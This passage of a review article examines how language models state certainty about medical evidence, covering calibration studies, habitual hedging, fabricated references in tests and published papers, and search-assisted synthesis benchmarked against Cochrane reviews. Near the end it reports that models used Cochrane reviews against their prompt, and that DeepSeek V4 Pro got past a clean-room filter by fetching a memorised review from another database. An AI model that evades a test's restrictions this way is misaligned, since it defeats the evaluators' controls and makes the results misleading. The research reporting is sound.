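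Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that they do not express, but the study's own checks show that this signal is mostly in the wording of the claims. A classifier that only counted words and strings of letters reached 78.9%, better than any of the probes, and adding the models' activations made it worse. Probes trained on two of the three grading systems and tested on the third scored 52.0%, barely above guessing. On new clinical topics the median score was 58.0%, with single topics ranging from 38.7% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The very high scores came from topics where recognising the source of a claim was enough to get its grade right.

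### What the grades measured

Of the 20,611 grades, 19,870 came from Trialstreamer, a database in which software extracts findings from reports of randomised trials and estimates each trial's risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this estimate and graded the best quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low". Fixed cut-offs would have put almost all the trials in one grade, so a trial graded "very low" was not necessarily bad.

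Risk of bias is only one of the five reasons GRADE lowers certainty. If the invented trial of drug A was well run, this ranking could have placed it at "moderate", even though a Cochrane reviewer would rate it "low" because it recorded only 45 deaths. The claims also gave the models little information. One claim that the study graded "very low" reports that polished surfaces "showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". Nothing in the sentence indicates how well the researchers ran the trial, so a human expert would have had to guess too.

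Most of the claims graded "high" have a different problem, which is that a classifier can easily tell them from the claims from Trialstreamer by style. Of the 513 claims graded "high", 395 describe medical reversals, practices that looked well supported until a trial overturned them. These 395 claims are typically 130 words long, compared with 22 for those from Trialstreamer.

The comparison between probes and stated grades was also uneven. The probes learned the grading scheme from 14,425 claims, while the models had at most eight examples. The median probe was slightly less accurate than always answering "low", which would have been right for 48.5% of the test claims.

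The same caution applies to Tayebi Arasteh's proposal to have a probe flag weakly supported claims for a clinician to check. The probes classified 70.6% of claims correctly, but flagging every claim would have been correct for 72.9%. They did rank claims better than chance (AUROC 69.2%), which could help someone with time to check only a few.

The study gives good reason not to rely on the grades these models state, but much weaker reason to think the models internally represent the certainty of the evidence more accurately than they state it. It did not test the leading commercial models. Tayebi Arasteh also notes that other prompts or light training might improve the stated grades.

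### Confidence in an answer

Most research on stated certainty concerns a model's confidence that its own answer is right, not the certainty it assigns to the medical evidence. That confidence can be high when the evidence is weak. For example, a model could reasonably be 99% confident that Cochrane found no eligible trials of stem cells for brain haemorrhage in premature babies, but this would not mean that the treatment is likely to work.

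Stated confidence is still useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

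As an invented example, suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 54 right (90%), and gives 40 with 80% confidence and gets 28 right (70%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 questions from Indian medical exams without supplying any papers, and had each model rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest calibration errors, at 0.060 and 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 (90.4% against 91.1%) but more overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.094. The older GPT-4o had the highest calibration error, at 0.127.

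Some of this error is noise, because Boie and colleagues calculated it separately for 20 specialties with 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time will be off by about 2.4 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of at least 0.02. The specialties differed by more than that, with an average error of 0.041 for skin diseases and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

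In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 questions from the same collection, and their results also show how much GPT-5 improved on older and smaller models. They compared each model's average stated confidence with its accuracy. They then replaced the correct option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted how often each model chose it.

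| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% | Chose "insufficient information" once the correct option was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% |

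GPT-5's confidence was close to its accuracy, while Mistral 7B's confidence was close to 100% even though half its answers were wrong. Warning the models that clinical details might be missing had little effect on their confidence. GPT-5's average fell only from 80.9% to 79.8% under the strongest warning, but the questions had not changed, so there was no strong reason for it to fall.

The last column is harder to interpret. Removing the correct option took no information out of the questions themselves, so a model that could work out the answer might reasonably not have chosen "insufficient information". A better option would have been "none of the above". GPT-5's average confidence did drop to 69.1%, which suggests that it partly detected the problem.

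A model can also be well calibrated on average without helping readers spot its errors. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers look equally trustworthy. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o's confidence ratings were nearly as uniform. It gave a rating of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 correct answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models typically state confidence between 80 and 100, often in multiples of five, and may be imitating how people express confidence.

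A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may not be well calibrated on questions about evidence. GPT-5 answered 67.8% of Wang and Chen's Cochrane questions correctly. If it had stated the same 81% confidence there as on the exam questions, it would have been overconfident by 13 points. Its confidence might well have been lower, but the test did not measure it.

### Hedging by habit

Models more often use words than percentages to indicate uncertainty. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* distinguishes lexical hedging, which uses words such as "may" or "possibly", from discourse-based hedging, which states a limitation, for instance that a study was small.

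Cochrane reviewers write "may" for a specific reason, such as the small number of deaths in the trial of drug A. If that trial had been 100 times larger, with the same death rates, the interval would have been about 0.76 to 0.85, and the reviewers could have written "reduces deaths". A closed-book model's wording would change only if the larger trial had also changed the text the model learned from.

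Medical authors use "may" about all sorts of treatments, sometimes after weighing the evidence and sometimes just to be polite or careful. A model trained on their papers can learn to use the word without learning when it applies. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote that myo-inositol "may be effective" against diabetes in pregnancy, much as Cochrane did. We can't tell from one sentence whether ChatGPT's wording reflected the Cochrane reviewers' judgement or whether it would have written the same about any supplement. Researchers could test this by asking a model about many treatments and checking whether it hedges more when the evidence is less certain.

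A model probably sometimes repeats a hedge from a review in its training data. In those cases someone did appraise the evidence, but the reader doesn't know who, or whether newer trials have made the appraisal out of date.

A stated limitation also doesn't show that a model has assessed the evidence. ChatGPT said that most of its stem cell trials were at high risk of bias, which sounds like the result of careful reading, but the trials were fictitious. A model can't appraise studies it doesn't have, and it may appraise them badly even when it does.

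### How readers respond

People who ask chatbots about health may not notice hedges. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about problems such as heartburn and chest pain, some written in a confident tone and others in a tentative one. Participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a seven-point scale. Accurate answers averaged 5.4 when the tone was confident and 5.3 when it was tentative. Inaccurate answers averaged 4.0 and 4.1, respectively.

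Readers therefore seem to have responded much more to the accuracy of the advice than to its tone. This is encouraging for common complaints, which many people know something about, but they would have less knowledge to help them judge advice about an obscure treatment. Even in this study, 36% agreed that one inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate. The study was exploratory. An AI tool wrote the answers, no clinician checked them, and everyone saw them in the same order.

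People also tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, according to UC Irvine's (2025) summary of research by its own scientists. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The summary suggests that adapting explanations to show uncertainty could narrow this gap.

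General warnings can lower trust in AI without making people more confident about when to rely on it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards explaining the risks of language models. The cards reduced trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and by more when they dealt specifically with health. Average confidence about when to rely on a model did not increase. It rose only among people who already knew more about AI, and it fell among those less inclined to think analytically. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the cards led to better decisions.

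## References that do not exist, in tests and in published medical papers

References should let readers check an answer, but some of the works that a closed-book model cites do not exist. Researchers began measuring how often this happens a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

On 12 April 2023, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write 30 short medical papers with at least three references each (*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, 2023). Of the 115 references, 47% did not exist, 46% were real papers with at least one wrong detail, and 7% were correct. More than nine in ten had the wrong PubMed number, which readers use to find a paper. The team did not check whether the claims in ChatGPT's papers were true, so the study can't show whether invented references go together with wrong conclusions. A study of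 migraine drugs from the same week checked both the references and the conclusions.

### Verdicts and references on 47 drugs

Moskatel and Zhang (2023), in *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, asked ChatGPT (also GPT-3.5) whether each of 47 drugs was effective for preventing migraine, and added "Give 3 citations if they exist." They took most of the drugs from US approvals and from a 2012 American Academy of Neurology guideline that grades the evidence for each drug. As a control, they added five drugs that nobody uses or has studied for migraine prevention. They searched Google Scholar and PubMed for every cited title.

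| Evidence for the drug | Drugs | ChatGPT's verdicts | References given | Real | Real and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, or graded effective or probably effective | 14 | 14 effective | 42 | 26 | 22 |
| Possibly effective | 7 | 1 effective, 6 limited evidence | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Too little evidence to judge | 14 | 3 effective, 2 some evidence, 5 limited evidence, 3 no evidence, 1 no opinion | 27 | 6 | 1 |
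| Guideline recommends against it | 7 | 3 some evidence, 4 limited evidence | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| No role in migraine prevention | 5 | 2 some evidence, 2 limited evidence, 1 no evidence | 12 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT got all 14 well-supported drugs right. About half of its references for those drugs were both real and relevant, compared with four of its 81 references for the other 33 drugs. Of the 115 different references Moskatel and Zhang counted, 76 (66%) did not exist. Another six had the title of a real paper but invented authors, journals or dates.

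ChatGPT's most worrying answers were about the control drugs. It reported some evidence that methotrexate (used for arthritis and cancer) and natalizumab (used for multiple sclerosis) prevent migraine. It reported limited evidence for famotidine (used to reduce stomach acid) and ceftriaxone (an antibiotic), but there was none for either. It cited three papers for each of the four drugs, and all 12 were fictitious. According to one, famotidine combined with a painkiller significantly reduced the frequency and intensity of attacks.

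Some invented studies contradicted the real evidence. The guideline recommended against the antidepressant clomipramine, but ChatGPT invented a 16-week placebo-controlled trial of 39 patients in which those on the drug had fewer and milder migraines. The citation included a real journal and a working PubMed number, which would have reassured many readers, but the number led to an article unrelated to headaches. ChatGPT placed 16 of its fictitious papers in the journal *Headache* and named the journal's editor-in-chief as first author of two of them.

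ChatGPT's verdict could be correct even when its references were invented. It correctly called the blood pressure drug atenolol effective, but none of its three references existed. The words "if they exist" may have had some effect, since ChatGPT gave no references for six drugs. One of these was acarbose, the only control drug it judged correctly. The results were similar when Moskatel and Zhang repeated 14 of the questions two weeks later.

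### Why the rates differ

These two studies used the same model within days of each other, but one found that 47% of references were fabricated and the other found 66%. Later tests found rates from almost zero to more than 90%, partly because studies defined "fabricated" differently.

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write essays on 42 subjects typical of first-year university courses, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. They counted a reference as real if a published work closely matched both its title and its authors. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) asked three models for the randomised trials that belonged in 11 published systematic reviews on the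 rotator cuff, the muscles and tendons that hold the shoulder joint in place. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

| Test | Counted as fabricated | Model (2023) | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | The work does not exist | GPT-3.5 | 47% of 115 |
| Moskatel and Zhang | The title does not exist | GPT-3.5 | 66% of 115 |
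| Walters and Wilder | No work matches the title and authors | GPT-3.5 | 55% of 222 |
| | | GPT-4 | 18% of 414 |
| Chelli and colleagues | Two of title, first author and year are wrong | GPT-3.5 | 40% of 139 |
| | | GPT-4 | 29% of 119 |
| | | Bard | 91% of 104 |

The fabrication rate depends on the rule used to classify references. Moskatel and Zhang counted the six migraine references with real titles and invented details separately. Under a rule that requires the authors to match, those six would probably have counted as fabricated, raising the rate from 66% to 71%.

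The task probably matters more than the definition. A model writing an essay on e-cigarettes can cite any well-known work that fits, but a model asked for trials comparing two shoulder treatments has only a few right answers, many of them obscure. A conclusion about medical evidence needs specific references like these trials. GPT-4 found only 15 of the 109 trials in the rotator cuff reviews, and only half of the real papers it listed were randomised trials, although the prompt had asked for no other kind of study.

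### Newer models with search switched off

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, still invented references in June 2025. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had it write six literature reviews on three mental disorders without giving it any papers. Of its 176 references, 35 (20%) did not exist. The rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others barely notice.

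Narrower questions also seemed to increase the risk of fabricated references, though not consistently. For binge eating disorder, 17% of the references in a general overview were fabricated, compared with 46% in a review of digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder, the general overview had the higher rate. Each review had only 17 to 36 references, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

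The best recent medical test comes from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models on 10 March 2026 for ten references on each of ten topics, with search switched off. Two specialists checked every reference without knowing which model had written it, and agreed on 95% of the scores before discussing the rest.

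| | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate | 31% | 77% | 27% |
| Minor error, such as a wrong page number | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Major error, such as a wrong title or author | 17% | 2% | 16% |
| Fabricated | 27% | 8% | 50% |

GPT-5.3 therefore did worse than GPT-4 did on essay topics three years earlier, but its task was harder. The prompt asked for exactly ten references per topic, all from 2020 or later, and told the models not to fabricate any. A model that could produce only six real references meeting these criteria had to break one of the instructions. All three models received the same prompt, so it does not explain why their results differed. It is unclear why DeepSeek-V3, the oldest, did best.

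As with the mental disorders, better-studied topics generally had fewer fabricated references. The three models together fabricated 7% of their references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, which has been studied in trials with thousands of patients, and 50% on combined brain monitoring, which has no large trials. Seifi and Seyfi treat this pattern as exploratory because each topic had only 30 references.

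*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports a much larger test of ten smaller and cheaper models, covering 69,557 references on biomedicine, climate science, engineering and AI. Software could not confirm 11% of the references from GPT-5-mini and 57% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate, 49%, so newer models were not always better. Every model did worse when asked for recent references than when asked for "seminal" ones, which other papers cite far more often.

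These rates are somewhat too high. Naser's software scored each reference out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and the main results treat any score below 80 as a hallucination. A second check found that 71 of 75 references scoring from 65 to 79 were genuine, as were 8 of 75 scoring below 65. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages.

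When Naser asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. People who ask a chatbot for evidence often ask for sources too because they want to be careful, and with a closed-book model that request produces the fictitious papers. Asking several models can help, since 96% of the works that at least three of them cited were real. But a work can pass this check just because it is famous, so the check is of little use for finding small trials.

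### What changes when the model can search

Models that can search the web generally invent fewer references, but they still get many details wrong. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with search on. The team checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems with 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude and 29.6% from Gemini. Only 0.6% of these errors were pure fabrications, which is about a dozen invented papers if the three models gave similar numbers of references.

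In 77% of the errors, the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article. A model could make this error by naming the right paper and giving the wrong number, so the error does not establish Yesil Science's interpretation that the models cited real papers for claims those papers don't contain.

Other tests with search available give mixed results. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT about 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines in February and March 2026. They classed 7% of 2,736 references as fabricated and found only 49% correct in every detail. They counted real studies missing from PubMed as fabricated, and they did not record when ChatGPT had searched. *Trust, truth and transparency* reports that five of nine AI tools invented no references in answers about surgery, while Grok 3 invented 34% of its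 references.

Asking for a longer list can also lead to more invented references. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on cardiology topics, no tool invented a reference when asked for up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were fictitious, all of them after the 11th.

### The Lancet audit

Tests like these show what a model writes before anyone checks it. Two large audits from May 2026 suggest that authors often don't remove the invented references before publication.

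In a research letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues looked for fabricated references in 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The papers were published between January 2023 and February 2026. The team defined fabricated references as those "whose claimed titles correspond to no existing publication", according to the extract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. They found 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026).

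Accounts of the audit use two different units. An interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, gives the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. One paper can contain several. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one, which rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (about 4, 22 and 36 per 10,000).

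Review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. In the interview, Topaz gives the rates as 16.7 and 10.6 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, but these are almost certainly counts of papers with at least one fabricated reference. Across the whole audit there were 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which could be the average of his two figures only if nearly every paper were a review. The audit also found that 11.4 papers per 10,000 were affected, which fits his figures if about one paper in eight was a review.

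To find fabricated references, the team compared each of the 97.1 million references that had an identifier, such as a PubMed number, with the record the identifier led to. If the two did not match, they searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A language model then helped separate invented works from harmless differences such as shortened titles, and people checked the results.

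At this scale, even one false alarm per 10,000 references would produce about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the 4,046 fabricated references the team reported. Topaz puts the accuracy of the process at 91%. This is presumably the share of flagged references that really were fabricated, because Practical Neurology notes that the validation estimated precision but not recall. If so, about 3,700 of the 4,046 were fabricated, and nobody knows how many others the process missed.

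### An estimate of 146,932 in one year

The second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where researchers post papers before a journal has reviewed them, and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central.

Zhao and colleagues searched for every title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of references. They used a language model to remove items that were not academic works and repair badly extracted titles, then looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Even in papers written before ChatGPT, a small share of references remained unmatched, because some real works are missing from the databases and some titles contain errors. They therefore counted only the increase over this earlier level as hallucinated. In an invented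 example, if 1.00% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.27% in August 2025, they would attribute 0.27% to hallucination.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That amounted to about 12,700 references that month, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to December, the team estimated 146,932 such references for the whole of 2025. This method can't identify which individual references are fabricated, and the estimate would be wrong if the share of real works that the databases fail to match has changed since 2022.

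The two audits disagree about how common fabricated references are in medicine. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is about one reference in 370. The Lancet team found a peak of 56.9 per 10,000 papers, which is about one reference in 6,900, since they checked about 39 references per paper. The Lancet figure is very likely too low, because the team skipped references without an identifier, and a work that does not exist has no identifier of its own. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, 54% of the fabricated references had none. Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but it could be wrong in either direction. Both audits found a steep rise from about the middle of 2024.

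### Chatbots or paper mills?

Neither audit proves that language models wrote the fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell authorship of them, as possible causes. In one journal, they found 11 papers from a single year that shared two authors, covered unrelated fields and contained 15 fabricated references in total. One or two specialists who used a chatbot carelessly would be unlikely to publish on so many subjects.

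Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that language models played a part. Across the subfields of arXiv, those where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. They also found that the increase came mostly from papers with a few unmatched references, rather than from a small number of papers full of them. This doesn't rule out paper mills, because the 11 suspicious papers averaged 1.4 fabricated references each, the same as the affected papers in the Lancet audit as a whole.

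The timing is harder to explain, because the steepest increase in nonexistent references began about 18 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Topaz points out that a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, but that can't explain the delay on arXiv, where papers appear without waiting for journal review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise may have followed the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that add citations automatically. Paper mills and chatbots also overlap as explanations, because a paper mill can use a chatbot to write its papers.

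### From a draft into the literature

A chatbot can add a fictitious reference even when the author hasn't asked for references. Topaz became interested in invented references after using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references and had checked all of his, but the chatbot inserted a fictitious one during the revisions, which he missed and the journal's editor noticed.

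In a survey of 94 researchers for *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. The survey was small and the project focused on computer science, so the figures for medicine may differ.

Journals do not seem to catch many of the errors either. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the references counted as hallucinated remained. Some of these may be real works missing from the databases, which authors had no reason to remove. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had not been corrected or retracted.

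Software can help check references, but someone still has to go through what it flags. Badalova and Mayr tried five tools on 104 references, of which 33 were fabricated or had other problems. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. At those rates, a journal that ran RefChecker on 10,000 references, 27 of them fabricated, would catch about 26 of the fabricated ones but also get roughly 5,000 false alarms. The test was small, and a clean list of references would probably cause fewer errors than text extracted from a PDF. But Xu and colleagues had a similar experience with their own software. Sixteen people spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references and found that 739 were invalid.

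A fictitious paper also becomes harder to detect once a published paper cites it. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an author who looks up the title may find it there. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so their estimate leaves out fictitious papers that were cited repeatedly.

Review articles may be more exposed to invented references because their authors cite so many papers. An invented trial is unlikely to get into the meta-analysis of a Cochrane review, since the reviewers need the trial's report to extract its data. It could more easily get into the introduction or discussion, or into a review whose authors describe studies without extracting their data. Guideline panels could also get invented studies directly from a model if they use one for drafting. In *Large Language Models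 for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT invented 12 studies in draft updates to a guideline on a rare lymphoma.

Paper mills can also affect reviews through articles that exist but report fabricated research. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* found that 17 of 299 systematic reviews cited such articles at least three times. The US government cited one of these reviews in a 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. A reference checker would accept all of the paper mill articles because they are in the databases.

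### Real papers that do not support the claim

A reference can also be real but fail to support the claim, which only someone who opens the paper will notice. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) call such citations "contextually unsupported" to distinguish them from fabricated ones.

Most of the tests described here did not look for this error. Bernstein and colleagues found that 49% of references were fully correct, and they therefore treat that figure as an upper limit on the share a clinician could rely on. Zhao and colleagues believe that real papers cited for claims they do not support are more common than invented papers, but did not count them. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior trainee on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of the references it gave were fabricated or misrepresented, even when its answers were correct.

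In the migraine study, Moskatel and Zhang checked whether the real papers that GPT-3.5 cited were relevant to the question. Of the 44 in the table, 18 were not. For acebutolol, a blood pressure drug that the guideline recommends against for migraine, ChatGPT cited three real papers, none of them relevant to whether the drug prevents migraine.

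## Whether supplying the studies removes the errors

A model given the source papers can copy references and risk ratios instead of recalling them. Researchers can measure how much this helps by asking the same model the same questions with and without sources. Any errors that remain when the model has the sources must have a cause other than missing papers. The results depend heavily on whether researchers supply the finished expert review, the individual trials, or just a search tool.

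### Giving the model the answer

Wang and Chen retested GPT-5 on 500 of the Cochrane questions it had answered wrongly without papers in 2025, this time adding different texts to the prompt. With the abstract of the review behind each question, GPT-5 got 79% right. With three PubMed abstracts chosen for their similarity to the question, excluding the review itself, it got 23% right. With random abstracts it got 10% right, which Wang and Chen attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

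The 79% measures reading comprehension rather than synthesis, because the reviewers had already found the trials, pooled them and graded the result. GPT-4o had written both the question and the correct answer from the same abstract that GPT-5 was given, so GPT-5 only had to find the relevant sentence. For example, the abstract on antiplatelet drugs states the risk ratio that GPT-4o-mini had failed to recall.

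GPT-5 may have read the studies even better than this figure suggests. Wang and Chen found in their check that about 8% of items were neither consistent nor partly consistent with the review. If GPT-5 had disagreed with all of those labels, they would make up a quarter of its recorded errors, enough to account for the 21% that remained.

The three PubMed abstracts are closer to what a clinician's search would produce. Wang and Chen estimate that they would raise GPT-5's accuracy on the whole dataset from 67.8% to 75.2%. The figure matches a simple sum, in which 23% of the wrong answers become right:

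67.8% + 0.23 × 32.2% ≈ 75.2%

This estimate assumes that the abstracts never turn a right answer into a wrong one. If they did so for 11% of the right answers, the whole gain would disappear. Some of the gain is also random variation between runs. If rerunning the test corrects 10% of the wrong answers but leaves overall accuracy unchanged, it must also turn about 5% of the right answers wrong, and the estimate falls to about 72%.

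### Search with and without the expert review

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested whole conclusions instead of verdicts. They asked models to write a paragraph answering the question behind each of 268 Cochrane reviews published after January 2025. Software split each paragraph and the review's Authors' Conclusions into single facts. Factual precision is the share of the model's facts that the review supports, reduced if any contradict it. Recall is the share of the facts in the Authors' Conclusions that the model covers, and F1 again combines the two. The Authors' Conclusions scored 0.95 when submitted as answers.

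Each model worked first without tools, then with web and paper search, and finally in a clean-room test, where a filter removed Cochrane's pages, search results with "Cochrane" in the title and anything published after the review. Princeton CITP's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* explains that a model could simply find the expert answer without such a filter. The table gives the F1 scores of the models tested in all three conditions.

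| Model | No tools | Search | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| Kimi K3 (100 reviews) | 0.311 | 0.338 | 0.308 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.228 | 0.389 | 0.248 |
| *Average* | *0.288* | *0.369* | *0.285* |

Search raised the average by 0.08, and blocking the expert review removed the entire gain. By this measure, models that could look up trials but not the finished review did no better than models writing from memory. (The last four models may have seen some of the reviews in training, because their developers do not publish knowledge cutoffs.)

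The models often found the review when the filter was off, even though the prompt told them not to use Cochrane reviews. In the clean-room test, the filter intervened in 50% to 82% of Google searches by the systems that relied on Google. DeepSeek V4 Pro got around the filter by using a review identifier it had memorised to request the article from another database. The team then closed that route.

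The F1 scores probably understate what the trials contributed, though. Six of the seven models had higher recall in the clean room than when working from memory, with GLM 5.2's rising from 0.279 to 0.403. Precision fell for all seven, mostly because the models added claims that the review did not confirm. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of unsupported claims rose from 48% to 60%. Some of these may be correct details from real trials that the reviewers left out of their abstract, and the scoring can't distinguish them from invented ones.

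The filter may also have removed useful evidence. It blocked any web page containing the word "Cochrane", and many systematic reviews by other teams mention Cochrane because they searched its database or used its methods. Few pages were wrongly blocked in a hand check of 150 search results and pages, but a clinician using a chatbot would not have this restriction.

Contradicted claims are better evidence that search left errors in place, because they can't be explained as extra detail. They accounted for 3.9% of GPT-5.1's facts without tools and 4.5% in the clean room, and for 3.8% and 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Only Gemini 3 Pro improved, from 7.7% to 6.3%. Claude's answers also became longer, and the share with at least one contradiction rose from 57% to 74%.

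Newer models have made some progress. SciConBench, the test's public leaderboard, scores every model under clean-room rules. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol reached an F1 of 0.411 on 185 newer reviews, compared with 0.337 for o3-deep-research, an OpenAI model built for long web searches and the best system in the original test. The other six models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall (0.481) but the lowest precision (0.264), so it covered more of the experts' facts than GPT-6.1 Sol but also made many more claims that the reviews did not support. Jung and colleagues report no score without tools for GPT-6.1 Sol, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from better use of sources and how much from better memory.

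### Errors after a successful search

To find out where the process fails, Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs of models at work. In 18 they found that the model had relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In six they found problems with how the model searched for or chose studies, such as preferring older studies to newer, better ones. At least four logs had both kinds of failure.

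Some of the synthesis failures closely resemble closed-book errors. Models reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the documents they had retrieved. They also turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, sometimes after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. Even with the right paper in the prompt, a model can evidently still take a number or a degree of certainty from elsewhere.

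For instance, with search turned on, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, reduces cardiovascular disease. Cochrane called the evidence on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and rated its certainty low to very low.

Another example is harder to classify. On strokes caused by bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no statistically significant benefit from early open surgery. Cochrane concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues count this as getting the direction of the effect wrong. But the model's statement covers only early open surgery, while Cochrane's covers clot removal in general, and the model may have described those large trials accurately. If so, the error was answering a narrower question than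 the one asked.

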